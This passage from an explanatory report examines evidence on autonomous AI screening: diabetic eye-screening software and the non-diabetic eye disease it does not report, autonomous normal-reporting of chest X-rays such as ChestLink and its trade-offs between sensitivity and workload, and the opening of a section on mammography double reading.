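Another objection is that screening is pointless, or even cruel, if patients can't get treatment afterwards. Wilson and Jungner's classic criteria for screening programmes require facilities for diagnosis and treatment to be in place first. Defenders reply that software frees up specialists' time by keeping healthy people out of their clinics.

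*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of that reply at an overcrowded eye clinic in Bangladesh with three specialists. The trial randomised 105 clinic days. On 51 of them, eligible patients with diabetes whom the software cleared finished their visit without seeing a specialist. On the other 54, every patient saw a specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by people with diabetes per specialist hour on software days and 1.14 on the others, a gain of 40%.

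That gain comes from counting a clearance by the software as a completed visit. The specialists saw 858 people with diabetes in 763 hours on software days and 920 in 819 hours on ordinary days, which is 1.12 an hour in both cases. The other 331 visits counted on software days were by people the software had cleared. Clearing them freed places for others in the queue, which matters in a clinic that turns people away. But the number of eye treatments scheduled per day did not rise (0.61 on software days and 0.70 on ordinary days, a difference that could be chance). The trial supports the claim that software shortens queues, but it provides no evidence that more people got treatment.

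The 331 cleared patients had already reached a specialist clinic, so they could not gain from better access. The fair benchmark for them was the specialist they would otherwise have seen. Measured against human graders, the software had an estimated sensitivity of 93.9% in the trial, so it probably sent a few people with disease home. A specialist might also have noticed eye diseases that the software doesn't look for.

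A false all-clear can also be worse than no examination, because people who know they are overdue may still book a test, while people with a clear result have no reason to. In the example of 1,000 people, the software would wrongly clear 26 people with disease. The specialist would wrongly clear 27, and another 100 would go unexamined. By those numbers the software adds no false reassurance, but a specialist who detected 95% of disease would wrongly clear only five people. A missed case does less harm if the disease is early and the patient returns in a year, and most of the cases IDx-DR missed in its main trial could have waited that long. The harm is greater if the patient doesn't return, and clinics have less reason to chase patients the software has examined, because American quality measures count that examination as the year's eye test.

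The objection about fairness is harder to settle with numbers. If wealthier patients see specialists and poorer patients get software, accepting a less accurate test because the alternative is no test could make the shortage of specialists permanent. Supporters reply that refusing the software does not produce a specialist, and that the gains at Johns Hopkins were largest among Black patients and those on Medicaid. That reply is convincing while the shortage lasts, but it does not justify keeping the lower standard once human readers become available. Surveys in England and in poorer settings suggest that patients and practitioners support AI screening provided that humans keep oversight.

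*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that use of the software has grown quickly overall, but that American clinics serving minority, rural and low-income communities have so far been slower to adopt it.

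## What goes unnoticed when software looks for one disease?

The trials of eye-screening software count only diabetic eye disease. If someone has glaucoma but no retinopathy, a negative result counts as correct and raises the software's specificity.

A person who grades a retinal photograph for diabetic damage may also notice signs of other diseases and can refer the patient for them. Glaucoma, a gradual loss of the optic nerve, enlarges the cup, a pale hollow in the optic disc. Age-related macular degeneration leaves yellowish deposits called drusen near the centre of the retina. The grader may also see a blocked vein, or a pigmented lesion that is usually a harmless naevus but occasionally a melanoma. IDx-DR detects and reports only diabetic damage, so a patient with a suspicious optic nerve can get the same result as a patient with healthy eyes.

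The English proposal to let software read first has the same gap, because graders would no longer see most of the photographs that the software clears.

### How much other disease do graders see?

In the largest count, *Evaluation of the prevalence of non-diabetic eye disease detected at first screen*, Ramachandran, Schmiedel and colleagues (2021) audited the first screening visits of 22,771 people with diabetes in Auckland, New Zealand, between 2008 and 2018. Technicians there fill in a form that lists non-diabetic eye conditions, and senior graders review every abnormality. They recorded at least one such condition in 45% of people.

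Much of that 45% needs no treatment. Drusen were the most common finding (17.7%), and the graders did not separate the small deposits of normal ageing from the larger ones that indicate disease. Cataract affected 13.7%, but software often rejects those photographs instead of clearing the patient. The more worrying conditions were rarer. Neovascular macular degeneration, in which abnormal new vessels threaten central vision, needs urgent treatment and appeared in 2.9% of people. Suspected glaucoma appeared in 1.7%, a blocked vein in 1.3% and debris lodged in a retinal artery in 0.2%. Together these affected at most 6.0% of people, about the same as the 5.6% with retinopathy that needed referral.

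Other programmes in which people read the photographs found other disease at rates ranging from a quarter of the Auckland total to nearly as high. In Australian general practices, Nielsen, Cranstoun and colleagues (2011), in *Nondiabetic retinal pathology*, found signs of other disease in 31% of patients with adequate photographs. *Findings from a Statewide Teleretina Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program in Arkansas* reports other disease in 38.1% of 645 patients, 17 of whom had a swollen optic nerve. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network*, which covers American clinics for people with little access to care, reports it in 11.5% of 10,540 readable examinations. *Mobile Telemedicine Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy Using Nonmydriatic Fundus Photographs in Burgundy* gives separate rates for 10,220 French patients.

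| Programme | Any other eye finding | Suspected glaucoma | Macular degeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auckland | 45% | 1.7% | 2.9% (neovascular only) |
| Australian general practices | 31% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Arkansas | 38.1% | 10.9% | 2.6% |
| US safety-net clinics | 11.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Burgundy | – | 4.1% (any optic disc anomaly) | 3.4% (late disease only) |

The rate of suspected glaucoma varies sixfold, probably more because definitions differ than because patients do. The Auckland figure excludes people already known to have glaucoma. It covers people with a cup at least 0.7 of the disc's diameter, a difference of 0.2 in that ratio between the two eyes, a very thin rim of nerve tissue, or bleeding at the disc's edge. A looser definition would include many more people. These rates are based on what graders recorded, without a full eye examination to confirm it, so they can't show how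 much disease the graders missed.

The most relevant group for autonomous software is the people it would correctly clear. *Estimated Prevalence of Other Ocular Disease Fundus Photography Findings* used photographs from an American national health survey of 2005 to 2008. Among 757 people aged 40 or over with diabetes and at most mild retinopathy, 44.5% had at least one of 12 other findings, as did 36.3% of 4,053 people without diabetes. Most of what the software does not report is therefore ordinary eye disease that people without diabetes also have, and no diabetic screening programme would find it in them.

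Berrada, Crenier and colleagues (2026) tested retinopathy screening software on 353 patients at a Brussels diabetes clinic, where a retina specialist also graded every photograph. Anderson (2026), in *AI system shows high accuracy for diabetic retinopathy screening*, reports that 23.5% of patients were referred for newly found eye problems, but only 15.7% of those referrals were for retinopathy. About 83 patients were therefore referred, 13 for retinopathy and 70 for other suspected problems. The software's specificity for retinopathy was 98.7%, so it raised only about four false alarms. On its own, it would have referred very few of the 70 unless they also had retinopathy. Some of the 70 may have needed no treatment, since their problems were only suspected.

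### What did the IDx-DR trial record?

In the IDx-DR trial, the reading centre noted an enlarged cup in 11 of the 819 people analysed. The software flagged five of them and cleared the other six. The centre also noted drusen or wasting of the retina's pigment layer, both possible signs of macular degeneration, in 26 people. The software flagged 13 of them and cleared the other 13.

Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that a third of people with enlarged cups have some form of glaucoma, so the software would have cleared about two people with glaucoma (0.2% of participants). They add that some of the 13 people with drusen or pigment loss may have had disease that warrants preventive supplements. They call these figures observations only, because the confidence intervals include zero. That reason is defensible for the two estimated glaucoma cases but wrong for the 13 people with drusen or pigment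 loss. Because the researchers found these 13 cases, the true share can't be zero, and the interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.7%.

The trial probably undercounted other diseases. Its reading centre recorded drusen or pigment loss in 3.2% of participants, whereas the Auckland graders recorded drusen alone in 17.7% of people of similar average age. Graders working on a retinopathy trial may not have recorded all the small drusen.

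### Would finding it help the patient?

Abràmoff and colleagues defend looking for only one disease by arguing that screening needs proof of benefit. They wrote in 2018 that widespread evidence supports early detection of diabetic retinopathy, but not of glaucoma, macular degeneration and many other eye diseases, so they did not design the trial to measure accuracy for those other diseases.

Ramachandran and colleagues in Auckland, who were not defending a product, agree about glaucoma. They conclude that diabetic screening programmes should not refer glaucoma suspects to eye departments. Diagnosis requires tests of the field of vision and eye pressure as well as an examination of the optic nerve, and in the earlier studies they cite, only a minority of suspects had the disease.

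They disagree about macular degeneration. The neovascular form needs urgent treatment. Patients often don't notice the intermediate form, and finding it lets doctors advise them on diet and smoking. Ramachandran and colleagues want screening programmes to look for both, and they cite an earlier study that found combined screening cost-effective. They also want graders to report retinal damage from high blood pressure, which they saw in 976 people (4.3%) with no diagnosis of hypertension. This is a weaker reason to change the software, because a blood-pressure cuff would find hypertension more cheaply.

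The lack of proof that glaucoma screening works is a good reason not to photograph the whole population, but it does not justify ignoring a swollen optic nerve in a photograph the clinic already has. The swelling can be a sign of dangerous pressure in the skull. Reporting a finding from an existing photograph adds only the expense of a referral and the patient's worry, which are worth accepting for urgent conditions but not for every druse.

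### Disease that false alarms bring in

Software that looks for diabetic retinopathy can mistake another disease for it and send the patient to a specialist. Martin, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Ocular biomarkers*, looked for such cases at a Perth clinic for hard-to-control high blood pressure. They ran three programs on photographs from 433 patients, 406 of which were good enough to assess. At least one program reported diabetic retinopathy in 99 patients, of whom 29 had neither diabetes nor pre-diabetes. Two retina specialists examined the photographs of those 29 patients and found something worth acting on in 28. Twenty-one showed damage from high blood pressure, five showed a blocked vein and four showed macular degeneration.

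That is a very high yield, but the patients were unusual in that they all had high blood pressure, which can cause the same haemorrhages and exudates as diabetes. When a patient had several suitable photographs, the researchers also chose the one in which the programs found the most disease.

A more basic limitation is that the specialists graded only false positives. All three programs had cleared 251 patients, and nobody counted how many of those had a blocked vein or a damaged optic nerve. The study shows that patients with false alarms in this clinic usually had another disease, but not what share of those other diseases the software caught.

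Martin and colleagues also found that programs with fewer target diseases caught more incidental disease. The program built only for retinopathy flagged 24 of the 29 patients, one built for two diseases flagged 13, and one built for three flagged eight. They suggest that narrower training leaves a program more responsive to abnormalities in general, but there are simpler explanations. The comparison counted only retinopathy results, and a program with a separate output for macular degeneration can report drusen there instead. The single-disease program also flags images readily. In an earlier test, it flagged 17 of 193 images, of which two were real cases.

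The IDx-DR trial gives a little more evidence that false alarms catch drusen. The software flagged half of the people with drusen or pigment loss, compared with 29% of all participants, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It may have confused drusen with exudates, since both are pale spots, although some of these people may simply have had retinopathy as well. The software also flagged five of the 11 people with enlarged cups, which is compatible with the overall rate of 29%. The specialists in Perth listed no glaucoma suspects among their 29 patients. False alarms therefore seem to catch diseases that look like diabetic damage but offer little protection against glaucoma. They also become rarer as specificity improves, so a better retinopathy program would catch fewer cases of other diseases.

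### What a negative result may discourage

The American Diabetes Association recommends a comprehensive eye examination at diagnosis for people with type 2 diabetes and after five years for people with type 1. Savoy (2020), in *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, warns that other serious eye conditions may be missed if patients or their clinicians postpone that examination after using the software. American quality measures that count the software's test as the year's eye examination add to this risk.

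How often this happens is unclear. The Johns Hopkins study by Leong and colleagues covers only people who were referred, so it has no data on those the software cleared. The harm depends on how many people stop seeing an eye doctor after being cleared. Suppose the software clears 1,000 people, 60 of whom have one of the four more worrying Auckland conditions, and 30 of those 60 would otherwise have seen an eye doctor. If a fifth of those 30 now stay away, six people lose a probable diagnosis. The 30 who would not have gone anyway miss no examination because of the software.

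### Clearer results and periodic examinations

One remedy that costs almost nothing is to tell patients what the software did not check. The American rule for these devices, published in eCFR, already requires warnings in the labelling. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reproduces the requirement that the maker warn that the device is not for screening "for the presence of diseases or conditions beyond its indicated uses" and that it gives only a screening diagnosis. But the labelling is written for clinics, so a patient who hears "your eye test was clear" may never learn of these warnings. A result sheet could state that the test found no diabetic damage needing a specialist and did not check for glaucoma or macular degeneration. This would help only if patients then booked an eye examination.

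Sending everyone for a full examination every few years would catch more of what the software misses, but it would use up the specialist time that the software is supposed to save. Clinics could ration that time by age. In Auckland, people over 75 made up 9% of those screened but 53% of those with neovascular macular degeneration. The disease affected 16.2% of people over 75 and only 0.5% of those under 55. Examining only the over-75s in person would find over half of these cases with less than a tenth of the appointments. It would find a smaller share of the glaucoma suspects, only 23% of whom were over 75.

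A single-disease test can be nearly useless in a very old group. *Fundus camera and artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening*, an October 2026 pilot in a São Paulo shelter for older people, found no diabetic retinopathy in any gradable eye. The specialist found other abnormalities in 70 of the 76 eyes, including 24 with suspected glaucoma or an enlarged cup and 22 with a clouded view that suggested cataract. The sample is tiny, but a negative retinopathy result would have given a very incomplete picture of those residents' eye health.

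### Can the software look for more diseases?

Each disease added to a program adds false alarms. iHealthScreen, the maker of iPredict-DR, has a separate program for macular degeneration. It reached 90% sensitivity and 83% specificity in 845 adults over 50, according to AOP's *Scientists test AI system for detecting AMD* (2026). If 50 of 1,000 people had macular degeneration that needed referral, the program would find 45 of them and wrongly flag about 162 others, so fewer than a quarter of its referrals would be correct.

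Adding this test to retinopathy screening would make false alarms much more common. iPredict-DR cleared 91.8% of people without more-than-mild retinopathy in its own trial. If the two programs' errors were unrelated, together they would clear 0.918 × 0.83, or 76.2%, of people with neither disease, and the share wrongly referred would rise from 8.2% to 23.8%. The figure would differ in practice because the two trials enrolled different kinds of patients and the errors may overlap. A third test, for glaucoma, would add more referrals, many for a disease that a photograph can't confirm.

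A clinic with remote graders could have them review the extra alarms, but a primary care clinic that refers directly could not. A high threshold for the added diseases may suit that clinic better, so that the software reports only findings that need prompt treatment. Such software would miss more early macular degeneration than iPredict-AMD does, but would still detect some disease that retinopathy software does not report.

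Running two single-disease programs also leaves other diseases unchecked. The macular degeneration study excluded people with known retinal diseases such as diabetic retinopathy, and the program was not trained to detect them, according to ReachMD, a medical education outlet. The program sometimes flagged these diseases, but the study did not test how reliably it did so.

### What regulators have authorised

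Europe already allows broader autonomous eye screening than the United States. EyeArt holds a Class IIb certificate there for detecting diabetic retinopathy, macular degeneration and glaucoma from the same photographs, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Eyenuk gets greenlight to market AI screening system in European Union*. In the United States, it may report only diabetic retinopathy. A European patient could therefore learn more than an American patient from the same kind of photographs and the same company's product.

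iPredict has a similar split. It has had European certification since 2021 for retinopathy, suspected glaucoma and, in people over 50, macular degeneration, according to Eyes On Eyecare (2023). Australia approved it in 2022. The company applied for American clearance of the macular degeneration test in 2023. When the FDA cleared iPredict-DR in July 2026, the company was still working on clearances for macular degeneration, glaucoma and retinal damage from high blood pressure, according to Fierce Biotech's *iHealthScreen garners FDA nod*.

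The American rule does not limit autonomous eye software to diabetes, but the FDA's *TPLC* database lists the product type under that rule as a "diabetic retinopathy detection device". As of December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have authorised any autonomous program to screen for glaucoma or macular degeneration.

In November, however, the FDA cleared Mediwhale's Dr Noon CVD, which uses retinal photographs to estimate a person's ten-year risk of disease caused by clogged arteries, according to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease*. An American clinic could now use retinal photographs to screen a patient for diabetic eye damage and estimate their risk of heart disease without anyone checking the optic nerve.

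## How does software sign off a normal chest X-ray, and what does it miss?

Software that reports a chest X-ray as normal has to rule out everything a radiologist might mention, from a lung tumour to a broken rib, whereas eye-screening software can clear a patient by ruling out a single disease. The main example is ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit. Researchers have also tested several other companies' programs for the same job.

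### Seventy-five findings and one possible report

ChestLink relies on an earlier Oxipit program, ChestEye, which searches each film for 75 abnormalities, including tuberculosis and oedema (a build-up of fluid), according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. If ChestEye finds none, ChestLink writes a report saying the film is normal. Otherwise the film goes to a radiologist. In the version Sectra now sells, the radiologist receives these films in order of priority, with the suspected findings marked on the image, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*.

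According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, ChestLink issues a report only when it is highly confident that the film shows nothing abnormal, so radiologists still read many films that they would call normal. The company says it limits autonomous reporting to normal films because radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities and use the patient's history, which the software doesn't have.

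Restricting the software to clearly normal X-rays deals with the disagreement, but the software still lacks the patient's history. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the referral can recommend the scan.

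The list of findings also covers only 90% of the disease that hospitals see from day to day, according to Oxipit's *Here are the 75 Supported Radiological Findings Covering 90% of Daily Pathologies*. The software won't necessarily report the other 10% as normal, because an unlisted disease can produce a shadow that one of the detectors picks up. But a study with a thousand abnormal films contains too few examples of any rare disease to show how often the detectors catch it.

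ChestLink writes normal reports only for adults X-rayed standing up, with the beam passing from back to front. This excludes patients who are too ill to stand.

Oxipit introduces the software at each site in three stages. First, the software analyses the site's past films to estimate how many it could report there. It then writes preliminary reports on new films, and staff from the hospital and Oxipit review the cases where its report differs from the radiologist's. In the last stage, the software issues normal reports without a radiologist, and Oxipit says periodic audits continue.

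The early stages can supply enough films to test a claim of very high sensitivity. If the software missed none of about 3,000 abnormal films, a hospital could be 95% confident that the software's true sensitivity was at least 99.9%, the figure Oxipit advertises. But these stages reveal a miss only when the radiologist reported an abnormality, so they can't detect a tumour that both the radiologist and the software missed, although that patient would have been no better off without the software.

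### Why very high sensitivity leaves so few films to automate

In 2023, Plesner, Müller and colleagues reported in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* how software classified chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The program was ChestLink, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. Thoracic radiologists who did not know the software's results labelled 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 617 of those critical.

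The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal films (99.1%) and all but one of the critical ones. The one it missed showed a faint shadow suggesting pneumonia, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. But the software also flagged 309 of the 429 normal films, so it could have correctly reported only 120 films (28% of the normal ones and 7.8% of the total).

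*Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Chest X-Rays with No Significant Findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of ChestLink on 9,579 films from primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. One of the researchers worked for Oxipit. The software missed nine of the 4,935 films with significant findings (99.8% sensitivity) and cleared 1,692 of the 4,644 without (36.4% specificity). The misses were four slightly enlarged hearts, four slight increases in lung shadowing and one small collection of fluid around a lung.

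| Per 1,000 films | Danish hospitals | Finnish primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Normal films cleared | 78 | 177 |
| Abnormal films cleared by mistake | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Total removed from the worklist | 85 | 178 |
| Normal films left for radiologists | 202 | 308 |
| Abnormal films left for radiologists | 713 | 514 |

In a Danish study, one in 13 of the films the software cleared had some abnormality, but only one in 130 had a critical abnormality. In a Finnish study, the error rate was one in 189. The two studies defined "abnormal" differently, which may explain part of the gap.

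The share of films that the software correctly removes equals its specificity multiplied by the share of films that are normal. In Denmark, both were 28%, which gives 7.8%. In Finland, they were 36.4% and 48.5%, which gives 17.7%. With its Danish specificity, the software would still have removed 13.6% of the Finnish films, so Finland's higher share of normal films explains more than half of the difference. The share also varied by setting within Denmark, where the software could report 11.6% of outpatient films, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023).

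Specificity is low because some normal films look like abnormal ones. A nipple shadow can resemble a spot on the lung, for example, so a threshold low enough to catch nearly every faint spot will also flag many nipple shadows.

ChestEye, which assists radiologists and does not report alone, is an example of a more permissive setting. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, a 2025 study of 1,470 mostly ambulatory patients, it labelled 74% of films as having no heart or lung findings, including 93 of the 263 abnormal films. Used alone, it would have removed 741 of every 1,000 films from radiologists' workload and missed 63 abnormal ones.

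Removing normal films also leaves radiologists with a higher proportion of abnormal ones. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who mostly see disease could become less sure of what normal looks like, and that trainees would get too little practice. At the settings in these two studies, the share of normal films would fall modestly, from 28% to 22% of the Danish worklist and from 48% to 37% of the Finnish one.

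### Does the software make worse mistakes than radiologists?

In the 2023 Danish study, doctors writing clinical reports identified only 72.3% of the abnormal films (779 of 1,078, after the researchers excluded inadequate reports). The software looks far better in this comparison, which exaggerates its advantage over the doctors.

"Abnormal" included minor findings, which a radiologist may see but leave out of the report because they don't matter to the patient. The software also flagged more than nine in ten of all the films. A program that flagged every film would reach 100% sensitivity but save no work. Radiologists reported 93.5% of the critical films as abnormal, and the software flagged 99.8%. This comparison is fairer and still favours the software, but mainly because the software could pass doubtful films to someone else, while the radiologists had to decide.

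*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner and others, 2024) addressed this problem with films from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. The study used another commercial program, which its maker had adapted to give each film a single score for how likely it was to be remarkable. Two radiologists classed 1,231 films as remarkable and 730 as unremarkable. Unremarkable films could have some predefined minor findings.

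RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) reports that the program correctly cleared 24.5% of unremarkable films at the strictest threshold (99.9% sensitivity) and 52.7% at the loosest (98%). The strictest setting would clear about 179 unremarkable films and miss about one remarkable film, while the loosest would clear about 385 and miss about 25. Moving from the strictest to the loosest would add roughly one miss for every nine additional unremarkable films cleared.

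The researchers also set the program to the same sensitivity as the clinical reports, 87.2%, so that each missed 158 films. A radiologist then graded each miss without knowing who had made it. A miss was critical if the radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked that someone had acted on the finding, or explicitly asked for follow-up imaging. It was clinically significant if the finding should have led to some action, and insignificant if it belonged in the report but would have changed nothing.

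The program's misses were more serious on average than the radiologists'. Louis Plesner, the lead author, thinks this is because the software doesn't consider the patient's condition when it interprets a film, as radiologists do. A radiologist is more likely to overlook or omit findings that don't matter, while the software's misses depend on how faint the finding is. Software as sensitive as a radiologist could therefore still be more dangerous, so Plesner concludes that it has to be more sensitive than the radiologist it replaces.

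When set to 98% sensitivity or higher, the program made fewer critical misses than the clinical reports, but it still made some. A 67-year-old woman had a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist reported it and she was referred for a CT scan. The program missed it at 98% sensitivity and caught it at 99%.

The study gives more support to a threshold of about 99% than to one of 98%, but it can't establish the exact number for other hospitals. The researchers calculated each threshold on the same films they used to measure that threshold's performance, and a single radiologist graded the misses. Plesner said a hospital should test one of the thresholds on new patients before anyone recommends wide use.

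### Who decides what counts as normal?

Nash and colleagues point out that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. A film that is normal for an 80-year-old with chronic lung disease would be worrying in a healthy 25-year-old. Some researchers count only films with no abnormality as normal, while others also accept healed fractures and other harmless changes.

The Finnish study shows how much this choice can affect the results. The software cleared 156 films on which the original radiologist had reported something. Two of the study's authors, both radiologists, reviewed these films and judged that 147 showed nothing significant. They counted healed rib fractures, slight thickening of the lung's lining and small areas of collapsed lung as insignificant.

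| Finnish films, scored against | Sensitivity | Missed per 1,000 films |
|---|---|---|
| The original reports | 96.9% | 16 |
| The reports after the second reading | 99.8% | 0.9 |

Keski-Filppula and colleagues give a sensible reason for the second reading: doctors in primary care order a chest X-ray to rule out treatable disease, and a long-healed rib fracture doesn't need treatment. But the second reading could only improve the software's results, because the two radiologists reviewed only films that the software had cleared and the original reader had called abnormal. They did not review the films that both had called abnormal, many of which probably had equally trivial findings. By the same standard, those would have counted as normal films that the software wrongly flagged, and specificity would have been lower than 36.4%.

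The researchers also classed findings visible only on the side view as insignificant, because the software at that time analysed only the frontal view, although such findings could still matter to the patient. The 99.8% is best read as the share of clearly important disease visible on the frontal view that the software flagged, judged without CT scans or later medical records.

A stricter program can instead flag too many normal films. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, a 2024 evaluation, software flagged 112 of 458 films that radiologists considered normal. The researchers suggest that some of these films showed old nodules or healed fractures, which the software detected correctly but the radiologists were right to ignore. Whether these count as false alarms depends on how the term is defined.

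So far, researchers have set their own definition of a normal X-ray in each study. Where ChestLink is used, the hospital and the company presumably settle the definition when they review disagreements during the supervised stage. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies to agree on a definition, or regulators to set limits, before hospitals start using the software. They also want makers to disclose the definition used in development. Otherwise, a hospital comparing two products can't tell whether the one that clears more films is better or just counts more minor findings as normal.

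### Results from 2025 and 2026

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent study. It reports a silent trial, in which software analyses new films as they arrive but has no effect on care. The program, Annalise CXR Enterprise, ran for a year at five hospital sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and classified 12,422 of 63,083 films (20%) as normal. Against the clinical reports, its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 35%.

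Based on the published percentages, radiologists had reported a finding on about 750 of the 12,422 films the software called normal. The researchers attributed 412 disagreements to errors by the language software that sorted the reports, and experts who reviewed the rest found 31 clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues report this as 0.05% of all films, but a patient whose film the software cleared would care more about the rate among cleared films, which is 0.25%, or one in 400. Most of the missed findings were subtle or lay behind other structures.

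This trial is stronger than the earlier studies because it was large and prospective, and no one selected suitable films afterwards. Its main result still depends on experts' judgment of which missed findings mattered, as in Finland. The researchers propose moving the films that the software clears to the back of the queue, but a radiologist would still read them.

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) report far more optimistic figures in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. They pooled 11 studies and found a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%. They conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use, but rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

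The pooled specificity is almost certainly much too high. For a British study by Dyer and colleagues, the review lists a specificity of 98.3%, but Keski-Filppula and colleagues report that the software in that study cleared only 24.9% of normal films. For a study of 575,549 preventive X-rays in Moscow, whose first author was also Vasilev, the review lists no false alarms. If that were true, every film the software flagged would have been abnormal, and 45% of people attending routine check-ups would have had something wrong. The review gives the usual range as 1% to 20%. The researchers probably counted every flagged film as abnormal.

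The counts of missed disease are more informative. The table gives them for four of the pooled studies.

| Patients | Films | Cleared | Share of abnormal films missed | Missed per 1,000 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch hospitals | 1,670 | 53.0% | 8.0% | 10.8 |
| Singapore hospital | 20,944 | 28.6% | 2.4% | 14.3 |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.6 |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 33.3% | 1.0 |

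The Indian program missed a third of abnormal films, but only one in 1,000 of the films it cleared was abnormal, because hardly anyone in the group was ill. The software in the Dutch study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, found a much larger share of the disease but missed more cases per 1,000 films. A low number of misses in a healthy population is a reason to start using the software there, but it doesn't show how the same program would perform in an emergency department.

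In Moscow, the software classified 315,491 films (54.8%) as normal and was wrong on 290 of them, or about one in 1,100. The study was one of only two prospective studies in the review, and it used the routine flow of films in a working service. But the review calls autonomous sorting a "proposed" model, so the result doesn't establish that patients went home without a radiologist seeing their films.

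Vasilev and colleagues suggest having two independent programs analyse every film and expect this to eliminate clinically significant errors. If their errors were unrelated, two programs that each missed 2% of abnormal films would both miss only 0.04%. A second program should still reduce the misses, but probably by less than this, because most of the lesions that the software missed in Storey and colleagues' study were faint or hidden, which would make them hard for any program to detect. It would also flag more normal films. Lunit (2025), a maker of radiology software, already advertises a feature that uses two AI engines to identify normal films, although it presents the product as support for radiologists.

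### Where does a normal report go out without a radiologist?

The clearest examples are check-ups in Lithuania of people who mostly feel well. Kaunas City Polyclinic uses ChestLink at its occupational medicine centre, which issues health certificates for jobs, driving and travel. If the software reports the X-ray as normal, the person can leave at once, according to Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation*.

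The company says ChestLink can report 26% of all chest X-rays at the polyclinic, which takes 110,000 a year. That would be about 28,600 X-rays a year, but this is an estimate of what the software could do across the whole institution, and the announcement describes its use only at the occupational centre. Trade coverage such as AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* repeats the company's account without independently confirming it.

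Šeškinės Poliklinika, another large public clinic in Lithuania, also uses ChestLink for occupational checks. According to Oxipit's *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance*, the software reports about 80% of these films and the examining doctor can proceed without waiting for a radiologist, although payment rules still require a radiologist to sign every report.

For the person being examined, this is autonomous AI, because the software's result determines the next step before any radiologist is involved. The radiologist's later signature provides a delayed check, which could still catch a missed tumour, only if the radiologist looks at the film before signing. Oxipit doesn't say in its account whether this happens.

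Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has used ChestLink only under supervision because a physician must still validate the result, according to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*. The hospital tested the software on about 20,000 films and found that it could report 15–20% of them. Leiden's radiologists read 80 to 100 chest films a day and spend three to four minutes on each, so full autonomy would save roughly 36 to 80 minutes of reading a day. Checking each cleared film uses up some of that time. Leiden is studying whether a slightly lower sensitivity would make the saving worthwhile, and whether radiographers or physician assistants could do the checking.

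Norway's first pilot, at the Vestre Viken health trust, is also supervised. Under the plan Oxipit (2025) announced in June 2025, ChestLink would write preliminary reports for radiologists. The trust's implementation leader described use without radiologist review as a future goal, once the trust had documented safety.

British law still requires a human to sign the report, so the evidence from Britain comes from audits and silent trials, which did not change how any patient's X-ray was reported. At University Hospitals Birmingham, researchers compared ChestLink's classifications with 82,761 clinical reports, 37,048 of them normal, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. The work was retrospective, according to Oxipit's *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview with the hospital's audit lead. Smith (2023) and others at the company behold.ai studied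 NHS X-rays and estimated that the company's software could remove 20% of chest X-rays from the workload.

Sectra, which completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, recommends the autonomous version of ChestLink for sites that already run a semi-autonomous workflow and are ready to remove normal films from the worklist. A hospital that has bought ChestLink may therefore still have a radiologist reading every film.

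## Can software close breast and skin cancer checks alone?

Mammograms look easier to hand over to software than chest X-rays, because the radiologist is looking for one disease and nearly all women screened are free of it. Skin checks are similar, since only 6% of the moles and blemishes that British family doctors refer urgently turn out to be cancer. Software is now allowed to close cases alone in both fields. The mammography certificate is three months old, but some British hospitals were reportedly discharging skin patients this way by 2025.

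### Two readers for every mammogram

A shortage of breast radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several European countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), which reports the PRAIM study, describes how double reading works in Germany. Two radiologists independently read four images per woman. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. For every 1,000 women in PRAIM, radiologists did 2,000 readings, discussed 118 cases, recalled 42 women and diagnosed about six with cancer.

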